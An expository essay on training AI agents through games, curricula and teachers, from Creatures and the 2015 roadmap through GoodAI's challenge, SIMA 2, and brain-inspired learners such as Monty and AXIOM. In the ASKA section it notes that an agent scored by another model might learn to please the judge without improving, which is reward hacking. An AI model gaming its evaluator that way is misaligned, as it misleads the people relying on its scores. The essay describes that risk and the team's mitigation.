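Players of the computer game *Creatures* (1996), designed by the British programmer Steve Grand, raised small furry animals called norns. If a player typed a word often enough while a norn was looking at an object, the norn learned to associate the word with the object. The player could then type a simple command, tickle the norn if it obeyed, and slap it if it did something foolish. Each norn had a neural network of about a thousand simulated neurons. Tickles, slaps and events such as eating when hungry released simulated chemicals that strengthened or weakened the connections behind the norn's recent behaviour. Norns therefore had both channels that Turing wanted for his child machine, rewards and a language for orders. Their vocabulary was tiny, and a hungry norn might ignore an order and look for food.

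Middlesex University's *Project Overview* describes a plan for an assistant that would share a video game with its user, view the scene from its own position and take commands in ordinary language. Its designers wanted to build it entirely from simulated neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives, leaks some of the total at each step, fires when the total passes a threshold, and tires if it fires often. They started from the hypothesis that the brain stores a concept as a cell assembly, a group of neurons that excite one another strongly enough to stay active after the input stops. They planned to engineer three parts, language processing, vision and action, so that the user's commands would set the agent's goals. Norns, by contrast, picked up their words from the player.

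In *Raising AI*, Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett divide the ways a tutor can help a learner into nine types. The tutor can add rewards for good moves, split a task into parts, start with easier versions, or choose which situations the learner meets. The tutor can also take over the learner's controls for a while, demonstrate, call out the right action during play, explain in advance, or do the task together with the learner. They tried seven of these methods on small problems, such as crossing a 15-by-15 grid, and each reduced the training needed for perfect performance on at least one problem. They chose the examples to illustrate the methods and don't claim that tutoring always helps.

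Their pupil used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, which makes it easy to see where a tutor saves time. The pupil keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every action it receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$, and updates the table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

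Bieger and colleagues set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.05 and the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.75, started every entry at zero, and gave a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. When the pupil first reaches the goal, only the entry for its last move changes, from 0 to $0.05 \times 100 = 5$. The entry for the move before that can change only on a later visit, to $0.05 \times 0.75 \times 5 \approx 0.19$. Information about the goal spreads back by at most one square per success, and a pupil that begins 20 squares away will wander for a long time before each success. A tutor can start the pupil beside the goal and gradually move the starting point back, or take over the controls and steer the pupil to the goal.

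Tutoring can also mislead the pupil. If a chess tutor rewards captured pieces too highly, the pupil may delay a winning move to capture more. Explanation can convey the most in the least time, but it also demands the most of the pupil, which has to parse the language, remember what it heard, recognise the situations described and connect them to what it knows. Bieger and colleagues did not test explanation, because they could only have imitated it by writing nearly correct values into the table themselves.

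In *Machines that Dream* (2015), the brain researcher Danko Nikolić proposes an "AI-Kindergarten" to let trainers shape how a machine learns as well as what it learns. People show the machine how they want it to behave, and it works out rules for learning how to learn, which he calls its "machine genes". A phase of heavy computation, which he compares to sleep and dreaming, combines what the machine has learned from different lessons. He asserts that the result would be completely safe because people guide its instincts at every stage. However, he offers no experiment in support, and trainers can only give feedback on behaviour they see in the kindergarten.

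### The roadmap of 2015

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), at Facebook's AI laboratory, planned such a school in much more detail in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*. They wanted a machine that could learn a new concept through conversation about as fast as a person with similar prior knowledge. They also called their simulated world a kindergarten, but did not claim that it was psychologically realistic. Their machine would start without senses or innate knowledge, and it could receive more tutoring than a child would tolerate.

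The plan has three parts: the Learner, the Teacher and the Environment. The Learner is the system being trained, and the Teacher is a script that sets tasks, offers help and gives rewards. For each task, the Teacher stores a short list of acceptable responses and rewards only an exact match. The Environment is a second script, which runs a world of square cells containing walls, water and objects such as apples. The Learner perceives and changes this world entirely through words, as in an old text adventure game. The Teacher uses simple English, while the Environment accepts only exact commands such as "I move", so much of the Learner's work is translating one into the other. All messages travel over a single stream of bits, and each begins with a mark showing its sender or recipient.

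A reward is 1 or −1, and the Learner tries to maximise its average reward over time. This gives it a reason to prefer quick solutions, which leave time to earn more. Rewards become rarer as the tasks grow longer, and Mikolov and colleagues hoped that a mature Learner would be curious enough to continue without them. They also planned time off, in which the Learner could explore or replay recent experiences.

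The lessons come in levels, and the Learner can move freely among the tasks within a level:

1. The Learner repeats single characters, then words, then longer strings.
2. It copies a command from the Teacher and sends it to the Environment. It earns the reward even if it has no idea what the command does.
3. It earns the reward only if the command works. If it turns and walks into a wall, it gets nothing until it has carried out the order.
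4. It learns categories. "Turn" can mean left or right, and "pick an object" means finding out which object is there and naming it.
5. It learns names for sequences. After the Learner has moved twice, the Teacher tells it that this is called "move two times". Later, "find an apple" comes to mean moving and looking until an apple appears.
6. It learns to ask the Teacher for help.
7. It learns to read ordinary text, and can then look things up on the internet.

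A Learner that types at random needs the early lessons, even though they look very easy. If it chooses among the 95 printable characters, it will produce a given character about once in 95 attempts, but the seven characters of "I move." only about once in $95^7$, or 70 trillion, attempts.

In one example from the sixth level, the Teacher tells the Learner to ask how to find an apple. The Learner repeats this whole sentence to the Environment, getting both the wording and the recipient wrong, and receives no reward. It then asks the Teacher how to find an apple. The Teacher replies that it should turn right, move, move again and pick the apple. The Learner sends these four commands to the Environment one at a time, the Environment confirms each, and the Learner receives a reward of 1.

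In a simplified case where the Learner has only four possible commands, there are $4^4 = 256$ sequences of four, and the Teacher's reply identifies one of them. The reply therefore provides 8 bits of information, while a reward provides at most one, and usually much less because nearly every guess fails. A Learner that guessed a new sequence each time would need about 128 attempts on average. But the reply provides 8 bits only if the Learner understands "turn right", which the five earlier levels of lessons are meant to ensure.

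Mikolov and colleagues expected readers to object that AI researchers had tried toy worlds before, and that programs which did well in them had failed outside. They answered that their world was meant to teach efficient learning, as artificial sums in primary school prepare children for real ones. They also thought that the learning methods of 2015 could not store and combine skills, and that a simple world was the easiest place to expose and fix this weakness. Their plan assumed, without testing, that a Learner which had mastered a few hundred scripted phrases would pick up real language quickly once it began interacting with real people. They suggested a public competition to build such a Learner, with test tasks considerably different from the practice ones.

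### GoodAI's examination

GoodAI, a company in Prague, held the competition. Its founder, Marek Rosa, had made his money from the video game Space Engineers. In *Introducing our general artificial intelligence project with my personal $10M investment*, Rosa (2015) promised an artificial brain that would start with a few innate reflexes and develop "in the same way that children do". At the time, the project had an AI that could learn to play Pong.

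GoodAI's *School for AI* describes a toy world with simplified physics and a curriculum that runs from the world's most basic rules to the point where the AI could continue alone. GoodAI considers a curriculum good if it takes little time to teach and little effort to write, and leaves few skills for engineers to program by hand. Its staff soon found that they had no good way to tell an AI without language what it was supposed to do, a problem the roadmap had also tried to solve. They therefore made early language learning a priority.

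The competition opened in February 2017 and ran for six months, with $50,000 on offer across two categories, $30,000 for the best agent and $20,000 for the best idea. More than 500 people from 56 countries registered, according to Rosa (2017), in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*. Entrants had to build an agent capable of "gradual learning", which Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017), in *General AI Challenge Round One*, defined with two conditions:

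$$\varrho(\alpha_{1,2},\,T_3) < \varrho(\alpha,\,T_3) \qquad\qquad \varrho(\alpha_{1,2,3},\,T_2) \le c\,\varrho(\alpha_{1,2},\,T_2)$$

Here $\varrho$ is the number of steps an agent takes to solve a task. The untrained agent is $\alpha$, and $\alpha_{1,2}$ is the same agent after learning tasks $T_1$ and $T_2$. The first condition requires that earlier lessons make a new task quicker to learn. If the untrained agent needs 10,000 steps for $T_3$, an agent that already knows $T_1$ and $T_2$ should need fewer. The second condition requires that learning $T_3$ not slow the agent by more than a constant factor $c$ when it returns to $T_2$. This tests for catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

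The organisers built the challenge on the environment developed from the roadmap. At each step the agent received one byte (one of 256 possible symbols) and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and sent one byte back. It got no signal when one task ended and another began. To move on, it had to solve several examples of a task in a row, each within a time limit. The harder "mini-tasks" involved working with simple grammars, for example deciding whether a string belonged to a certain set. The organisers added easier "micro-tasks" to teach the skills these required, because they had found that puzzles an educated person solves easily are extremely hard for an agent that starts with no knowledge.

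GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports that the company received 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. It gave the agents 24 hours on a secret curriculum that modified and extended the public one. It also added a scrambler that disguised the symbols, so that "apple", for example, might arrive as "q%%7k". An agent could still find the repeated letter, but any knowledge of letters, digits or full stops that its designer had built in no longer applied. This removed the advantage that human knowledge gives to people and the programs they write, and made the test significantly harder.

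No agent completed the curriculum. The best finished almost 25 percent of the tasks, and some spent the whole 24 hours on the first one. GoodAI did not award the main prize. A jury that included Mikolov also declined to name a winner for the best idea, because it thought all the designs needed more work. It divided the $7,000 second prize among four finalists: a former astronaut, a software engineer, a physicist and an AI researcher.

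The organisers concluded that gradual learning was unsolved and deserved another round, and they kept the unsolved tasks secret for it. They decided to limit the 256-symbol interface to printable characters because it had caused needless technical trouble. They also found that some early tasks had moved on to a new example too soon, although they did not want to test learning from little data. They considered giving people the scrambled tasks to see how well a person does without familiar symbols.

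The roadmap assumed that the first lessons would be the easy part and that progress would speed up as agents accumulated skills. No entrant got far enough to find out whether progress would speed up. There were only eight agents, at least one of them written in evenings and at weekends, so the results can't show that the approach is hopeless.

### People as teachers

Scripts can reward only what their writers foresaw, so other researchers used human teachers instead. In 2016 Sida Wang, Percy Liang and Christopher Manning at Stanford introduced SHRDLURN, a game in which the computer starts with no knowledge of any language. The name is a pun on SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that followed typed commands about toy blocks using handwritten rules. The player sees some coloured blocks and a target arrangement, and can move the blocks only by typing instructions. The computer lists the actions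 each instruction might mean, with its best guess first, and the player scrolls down to the right one. The computer then strengthens the links between the words and the parts of that action, so that the right action is nearer the top next time.

Choosing from a list gives the computer much more information than a reward does, up to 6 bits if the list has 64 entries. The hundred players gave more than 10,000 instructions. The computer knew no English, so they could use another language or invent one. Players who used words consistently and built long instructions out of consistent parts got better results, so the teachers were also adapting to the computer. The computer learned quickly partly because its designers had given it a small formal language that could represent every possible action. It only had to match words to meanings it already had, whereas the Learner in the roadmap would have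 to work out the meanings too.

Without such a head start, an agent needs a lot of teaching. Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a platform called BabyAI in 2018 to measure how much. An agent moves around a grid of rooms, sees only the cells near it, and receives an instruction in a simplified English that allows more than $10^{19}$ sentences. In the easiest of the 19 levels, the agent has to go to a red ball in a single room. In the hardest, it may have to open locked doors, move obstacles and carry out several orders in sequence. The researchers ultimately wanted a human teacher, but used a scripted expert that could produce any number of demonstrations.

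The agents needed thousands of demonstrations to master the easiest levels and hundreds of thousands for some harder ones. At one minute per demonstration, a person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to give 300,000 demonstrations for one level of a game that a child could learn in an afternoon. The researchers concluded that learning methods would have to become far more efficient before people could train such agents themselves.

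Google DeepMind could afford human teachers. Its *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) describes a virtual playhouse with furniture, toys and a chat window, in which hundreds of participants set agents tasks, asked them questions and judged the results. The project collected more than 25 years of real-time interaction between people and agents, while a five-year-old who is awake for 13 hours a day has been awake for less than three years in total.

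Training began with recordings of people playing with other people, in which one asked for something and the other did it. The agents first learned to imitate these recordings. DeepMind found that it could not skip this stage, because an untrained agent moves at random and talks nonsense, and nobody can give it useful feedback. Next, people interacted with the agents and marked the moments at which an agent had clearly made progress or clearly made a mistake. A neural network learned from these marks to give a score $u$ to the interaction so far. In the usual model for such comparisons, the probability that a person would prefer a later moment to an earlier one is

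$$P(\text{later} \succ \text{earlier}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_{\text{later}} - u_{\text{earlier}})}},$$

so a rise of one point in the score corresponds to a probability of 73 percent, and a rise of three points to 95 percent. Finally, the agents practised by reinforcement learning with this score as their reward. People then judged the improved agents, and the cycle could start again.

In live tests, the agents reached 92 percent of human performance. Repeated correction helped most clearly in building towers. Agents that had only imitated people succeeded 28 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent after one round of feedback and 72 percent after two. Human players succeeded 61 percent of the time. Feedback can push an agent past the people it imitates, which imitation alone can't reliably do, because people can recognise a good tower more easily than they can build one with a mouse.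 The playhouse is good evidence that people can teach an agent by judging what it does, but this took a lot of judging even for one house full of toys.

### Pupils that arrive with language

Language models have since removed most of the problem that the roadmap was designed to solve, because a model already trained on a large amount of text does not need 300,000 demonstrations to learn what "next to" means. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters on BabyAI tasks. Before any training on these tasks, the model succeeded in 58.75 percent of its attempts and solved 90 percent of the tasks at least once in eight tries. Various kinds of practice raised its success rate to about 95 percent. The results are not directly comparable with those of the original agents, which had to interpret a grid, while this model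 works with text.

Wang and colleagues propose a method that Bieger would have recognized. They replay the opening moves of a stronger model's successful run to reach a promising position, then let the small model finish. Replaying more moves leaves the small model less to do. With this method, the small model solved every task at least once in eight tries.

DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) project shows the change within a single line of agents. The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) follows ordinary instructions in several commercial video games. It learned language from scratch, so it knew only the words that occurred in its labelled gameplay. The second version (*SIMA 2*, SIMA Team, 2025) is a Gemini language model with further training. It learned to act from English instructions only, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When told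 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasons that this means the red one.

SIMA 2 sees only the game's screen, not its internal data, and acts through keystrokes and mouse movements. Most of its gameplay training data consists of recordings of people playing. In some recordings, the player described afterwards what they had been doing. In others, one person gave instructions while watching another play, so the words came before the actions. This second setup resembles the roadmap's Teacher and Learner with people in both roles, except that SIMA 2 learns by predicting the recorded actions. A Gemini model added reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of examples. SIMA 2 then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check.

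SIMA 2 completed 65 percent of tasks overall, compared with 31 percent for the first SIMA and 71 percent for people (SiliconANGLE, 2025). These figures slightly understate the gap between SIMA 2 and people, because some tasks allowed only three seconds and people did better without the limit. SIMA 2 was still clearly behind people in combat and gathering resources. Julian Togelius, who studies AI in games at New York University, called the result interesting and noted that earlier attempts to train one system on many games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from the picture alone as "hard mode" in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

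SIMA 2 outscored its predecessor by more than ten points in two games that were not part of its game training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 task types. To gauge the difficulty, the team gave a sample of the tasks to people who had never played either game. On their first attempts, they completed about 32 percent of the tasks in ASKA and 19 percent in Minecraft. They improved so fast that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks.

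The team also tested ordinary Gemini models, without game training, on the tasks from its training games. The small model on which SIMA 2 is based succeeded 3.2 percent of the time and a larger one 7 percent, despite considerable work on the prompts. So these models understood the instructions but could rarely carry them out with a keyboard and mouse. Game training also made the model worse at other tasks. Compared with the original model, SIMA 2 scored 8 percent lower on a programming test, 15 percent lower on mathematics and nearly 20 percent lower on science questions. The team calls this a minor regression, but the drop in science seems too large for that description.

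### Learning a new game without a human teacher

The gap between 3 and 65 percent shows that training on gameplay matters. It is weaker evidence on whether the agent itself needs to play, because most of that training used recordings of other players. The SIMA team ran a better test of this in ASKA, where the agent learned entirely from its own attempts.

One Gemini model acted as teacher and suggested tasks that the agent could probably manage from its current position. Another watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent then trained on its scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it passed fewer than a quarter at first. After several rounds it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. When the teacher could choose the tasks, it concentrated on skills the agent was weak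 at, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. The resulting agent could follow a person's instructions to build a shelter within an hour, and it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2.

A Gemini model trained on scores from another Gemini model might learn to please the judge without playing any better. The team had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk. The shelter is stronger evidence, because each step of building it has to work in the game. The team repeated the exercise in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that produces an explorable scene from a description. Practice in city scenes also improved the agent's scores on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

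This experiment is close to what Mikolov and colleagues had in mind. A teacher sets tasks at the right level, the pupil tries them, and rewards shape what it does next. The language model has replaced the pupil's early lessons and the Teacher's script. A scripted Teacher could recognise only the answers on its list, whereas Gemini can judge an attempt at almost any task it can describe. Language models can also create the games. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), a coding agent receives a description of a skill, such as avoiding moving obstacles, and writes games that exercise it, along with instructions and programs that check for success.

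Other recent work does without a teacher. *NitroGen* (2026) trained a model to imitate players in 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, using a program to infer from the videos which buttons the players pressed. After further training on an unfamiliar game, the model did up to 52 percent better than one trained from scratch. This is a relative gain, which would raise a success rate of 20 percent to about 30. All of the training was static, and the result suggests that much of the skill of playing a game can come from watching people play.

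An agent may not need the keyboard. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents worked together to defeat the dragon that serves as the game's final opponent. They controlled their characters by writing programs, and coordinated through chat and a shared memory. Playing on the Easy setting, they won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths, or about one death every three minutes. The dragon took about half of that time, and the run cost an estimated $520, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. A year earlier, SIMA 2 was harvesting logs and fighting spiders in the same game. The Minecraft team avoided "hard mode", since a program can get the locations of things directly from the game. Even so, the result means that the 3 and 7 percent scores show only that the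 Gemini models of 2025 were bad at one way of acting. A newer model can achieve far more by acting in the way it does best.

On balance, language models have succeeded without the roadmap's main idea, but a smaller one has proved right. Mikolov and colleagues wanted the Learner to acquire its first words by acting on them and to read only at the end. Developers now start with reading, which works much better than anything the competition produced. No one has shown that a machine taught words in a simulated kindergarten understands them better than one that learned them by reading. However, games have proved a good place to teach a machine to act once it has language, and the ASKA experiment shows that a teacher who sets tasks and judges attempts can take the machine well beyond what it learned from recordings.

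Human players have a smaller part in this than the early projects intended. A norn remembered what its owner taught it, but SIMA 2 has only a short memory of its interactions, because a longer one would slow its reactions. So a player may have to teach it the same trick again the next day. DeepMind was still presenting SIMA 2 as its current game agent in August 2026. That month, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) announced plans in *From Atari to EVE Online* for research in EVE Online, a space game whose players have run a shared economy for more than twenty years. They chose it partly because an agent there would have to plan over months and keep learning without forgetting. The research starts in an offline copy of the game, away from the human players.

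## The case for copying the brain's learning system

Animals routinely keep learning without forgetting, as an agent in EVE Online would have to, and some researchers think the way to build such an agent is to find out how animal brains do it. The human brain is the only known system that can learn almost any skill from a few years of ordinary experience. It runs on roughly 20 watts, about as much as a dim light bulb (Tech Times, *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish*, 2026). Over thirteen years, that comes to about 2.3 megawatt-hours. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimated that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, more than 500 times as much. The comparison favors the brain somewhat, because it leaves out evolution and the ease of copying a trained model.

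People who want to copy the brain differ in how much of it they would copy. Some borrow a single idea and build it into an otherwise ordinary learning system. Others copy the brain's architecture, meaning its main parts and the signals that pass between them. The most ambitious want to map real circuits, neuron by neuron, and reproduce what they compute. Borrowing a single idea has the longest record of success and requires the least knowledge of the brain.

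### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

A learner that waits for the final outcome before it changes anything wastes most of its experience. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), gets a lesson out of every step by comparing each prediction with the next one. The learner keeps a value $V(s)$ for each state, which is its estimate of the discounted reward still to come. When it moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and receives the reward $r_t$, it computes an error and corrects the earlier estimate:

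$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

The error $\delta_t$ is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. As before, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracketed term in the Q-learning rule that Bieger and colleagues gave their pupil is the same kind of error.

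Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets a sip of juice worth 1. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and let all values start at zero. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the monkey expects nothing just before it.

| | Error at the light | Error at the tone | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Trial 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
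| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |

In the first trial the juice is unexpected, and the error of 1 raises the value of the tone to 0.5. In the second, the tone produces an error of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, which raises the value of the light to 0.225. The juice then produces an error of only 0.5, which raises the value of the tone to 0.75. In the third trial the light also produces an error, $0.9 \times 0.225 \approx 0.20$. Eventually the tone has a value of 1 and the light a value of 0.9, so neither the tone nor the juice produces an error. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error at that moment is $0 - 1 = -1$.

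Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this, and recordings in neuroscience rarely follow an equation so closely. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) described neurons that fired when the monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate at about the time the juice was due.

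The match holds for only some dopamine neurons, though, as the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone notes in an essay in Asterisk. A fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of internal state and outside cues and send signals to different compartments of the fly's centre for associative learning. Dopamine must therefore convey more than a single number for "better or worse than expected".

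### Replay in the Atari agent

DeepMind's Atari agent of 2013 combined this kind of learning with a process resembling memory replay in the brain. In rats, hippocampal cells that fire together while the animal explores fire together again while it sleeps. The Atari agent stored its recent experiences, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. At each update it learned from a few of these drawn at random, so it learned mostly from earlier experiences rather than the latest one.

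Replay lets a neural network learn from the same experience many times. It also keeps the network from training on long runs of nearly identical frames, which would pull its weights towards whatever is on the screen at the moment. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, measured the benefit by removing replay. In the game Breakout, their agent scored about 317 with replay and 10 without. The agent's replay only loosely resembles the rat's, however. The hippocampus often plays back whole sequences, several times faster than they happened, while the agent sampled single moments at random.

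### A learner and a built-in teacher

Both ideas leave open what goals a learner should have. A designer chose the Atari agent's reward, which was the game's score. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks evolution set the brain's rewards in much the same way. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes the brain as doing model-based reinforcement learning, which means it plans with a world model, but in a form that nobody has yet invented. His term "brain-like AGI" means a future general AI that uses similar principles.

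Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It starts with little useful content, rather like a neural network with random weights, and learns to model the world, make plans and predict how well those plans will go. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth. It produces reflexes and supplies the signals that train the learning subsystem. It also has crude senses of its own. Its superior colliculus, for example, detects looming shapes, movement and faces before the cortex has learned what a face is.

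The difficulty is to connect the two. The steering subsystem can react to a sting, but it contains no concept of a wasp, since wasps are something the learning subsystem has to discover. Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to forecast one signal from the steering subsystem, such as pain, goosebumps or the urge to flee. In the simplest version, an assessor adds up its inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$ and corrects the weights when its forecast $f$ differs from the signal $y$ that actually arrives:

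$$f = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(y - f)\,x_i$$

Suppose an assessor for pain has two inputs, one active when a child hears buzzing and one when the child sees yellow. Both weights start at zero, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. When a wasp stings the child, $y = 1$ and $f = 0$, so both weights rise to 0.5. Then the child looks at a daffodil. The forecast is 0.5 but no pain follows, so the weight for yellow falls to 0.25. After enough wasps and daffodils, the weight for buzzing approaches 1 and the weight for yellow approaches 0. The assessor has then tied an innate signal to a learned concept, although the steering subsystem still has no representation of a wasp.

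The assessors also respond to imagined situations. If the child thinks of climbing a tree with a wasps' nest in it, the world model activates the neurons for buzzing, the assessor predicts pain, and the plan becomes less appealing before the child starts climbing. Byrnes proposes hundreds or even thousands of assessors, including one for how good a thought is overall. Rewards vary by species. Marblestone suggests that beavers may find picking up sticks rewarding, and that such differences in reward explain why animals with similar learning systems grow up to behave so differently. Byrnes traces even compassion to innate rewards, which is why he treats the design of rewards as a safety problem.

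Some biology fits this division. Marblestone cites a 2023 study in *Nature* in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had specified those regions in detail and left the cortex to learn. But these regions also regulate breathing, temperature and hormones, which might require many cell types whether or not they teach the cortex anything. Songbirds are better evidence for an internal teacher. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came out closer to the memorised one than usual, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals.

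The weakest point is the claim that the cortex starts from scratch. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes lists Steven Pinker, most evolutionary psychologists and Josh Tenenbaum among those who would reject it, because they believe that evolution supplies the cortex with ready-made concepts or something like pretraining. Elizabeth Spelke's evidence that young infants understand objects supports their view. A 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which Marblestone describes, offers a possible middle way. The model has a simple innate detector for one thing setting another in motion. The thing causing the motion is usually a hand, so the detector can label examples of hands. The model can then learn where people are looking, since eyes tend to follow hands. An infant with a few such detectors might appear to have innate concepts that it in fact learned from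 very good labels.

Byrnes's theory is a plausible outline of a learning system, but the hardest parts are still to be filled in. Marblestone, who admires the theory, says that its details are far from validated and that the assessors are not fully worked out either as biology or as an algorithm. He thinks testing them would take large brain-mapping projects.

### Monty learns household objects

The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit led by people who worked with the inventor and neuroscience writer Jeff Hawkins, has built its first system, Monty, based on his theory of the neocortex. The theory starts from the cortical column, a small cylinder of tissue that repeats across the neocortex with much the same structure. Hawkins proposes that every column learns complete models of objects by tracking where its patch of skin or retina is on the object. Monty is named after Vernon Mountcastle,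 the neuroscientist who proposed that columns are the cortex's basic unit. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty's design, in which sensor modules translate raw input into a common format, learning modules stand in for columns, and a motor system moves the sensors. Engineers can replace one kind of module without changing the others.

Monty looks at an object through a small moving window. At each stop it records the window's location, the slope and curvature of the surface, and the colour. Its model of a mug is a list of such points in the mug's own coordinates. To recognise an object, Monty starts with thousands of hypotheses, each naming an object, a rotation and a place on the object. When the window moves, Monty updates the place in every hypothesis according to its rotation. For example, if a hypothesis has the mug turned back to front, a step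 of 3 centimetres to the right in the room is a step to the left on the mug. Monty then compares what it observes with what the model has stored at each hypothesis's new place, and adds or subtracts evidence. A mismatch in shape counts against a hypothesis, but a mismatch in colour does not, so Monty can recognise a blue mug using its model of a red one. If a mug and a soup can are both still likely, Monty can look where the handle should be to tell them apart.

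Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested their own system, Monty, on 77 simulated household objects, each shown alone. Monty learned every object from 14 viewpoints. It named 98.6 percent correctly in rotations it had seen before and 93.0 percent in new ones. With both new rotations and noisy sensors, its accuracy was 88.1 percent. When every surface also appeared the same deep blue, accuracy was still 73.1 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for guessing.

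After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about half of the objects from new angles, while a vision transformer, a standard type of neural network for images, recognised about 30 percent when trained from scratch. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their orientation. The transformers were not trained on altered copies of the images, which engineers normally add when images are scarce.

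The difference was largest when the systems learned the objects one at a time. The pretrained transformer kept overwriting what it had learned about earlier objects, while Monty lost very little. Monty's training makes this less surprising, because it was told which object it was looking at and started a new model for each one, so learning a new object could hardly overwrite the others. Leadholm and colleagues respond that Monty's whole memory, at about 4 million numbers, is far smaller than the transformer's 86 million. But the transformer was also not allowed to replay earlier objects, which is an obvious remedy for forgetting and has a stronger claim than most to being inspired by the brain. A similar caution applies to the finding that Monty needed about 528 million times less computation to train. Nearly all of the transformer's computation went into pretraining on more than 21,000 categories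 of image, and very little of that pretraining is needed for the 77 objects.

Monty also provides a small test of how much movement helps. A version that followed edges and curves like a finger identified 95.6 percent of the objects. When it could also choose where to look to resolve uncertainty, it identified 96.4 percent, and the typical number of steps fell from 30 to 28. Choosing where to look helped only slightly, perhaps because few of the objects were easy to confuse.

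The objects in these tests did not move, had no parts that Monty modelled separately, and did not change in response to Monty's actions. Recognition also takes more computation with every object Monty knows. The Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) lists later work on objects made of other objects, on how objects behave, and on ultrasound. These are the right gaps to work on, but until the team publishes comparable tests, Monty's results are limited to naming still objects.

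### AXIOM plays simple games

AXIOM, from the Vancouver company VERSES, resembles the brain more abstractly and contains no neural network. Its designers follow active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, a brain maintains a probabilistic model of the world and chooses actions it expects to bring preferred outcomes or useful information. The designers also built in some of the expectations about objects that Spelke and others have found in infants.

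Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, describe a model with four parts, which work in this order:

1. The model groups the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, colour and size.
2. It sorts the objects into types, so that what it learns about one ball applies to every ball.
3. It explains each object's movement with one of a stock of simple patterns, such as falling or sliding.
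4. It learns what makes an object switch patterns, for example a paddle coming close to a ball, and what tends to happen to the reward.

When no existing entry fits a new observation well, AXIOM adds one. Every 500 frames, it looks for entries to merge. Merging can turn several memories of losing a point when a ball reached the bottom of the screen into one rule that covers the whole bottom edge.

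VERSES tested AXIOM on ten games that its own researchers made with help from a language model. The games have plain coloured shapes, and a person can learn them in minutes. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn. VERSES compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns without a world model, and DeepMind's DreamerV3, which has one. The table shows each system's average total reward over ten runs and includes a version of AXIOM that received no bonus for gaining information.

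| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information bonus | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
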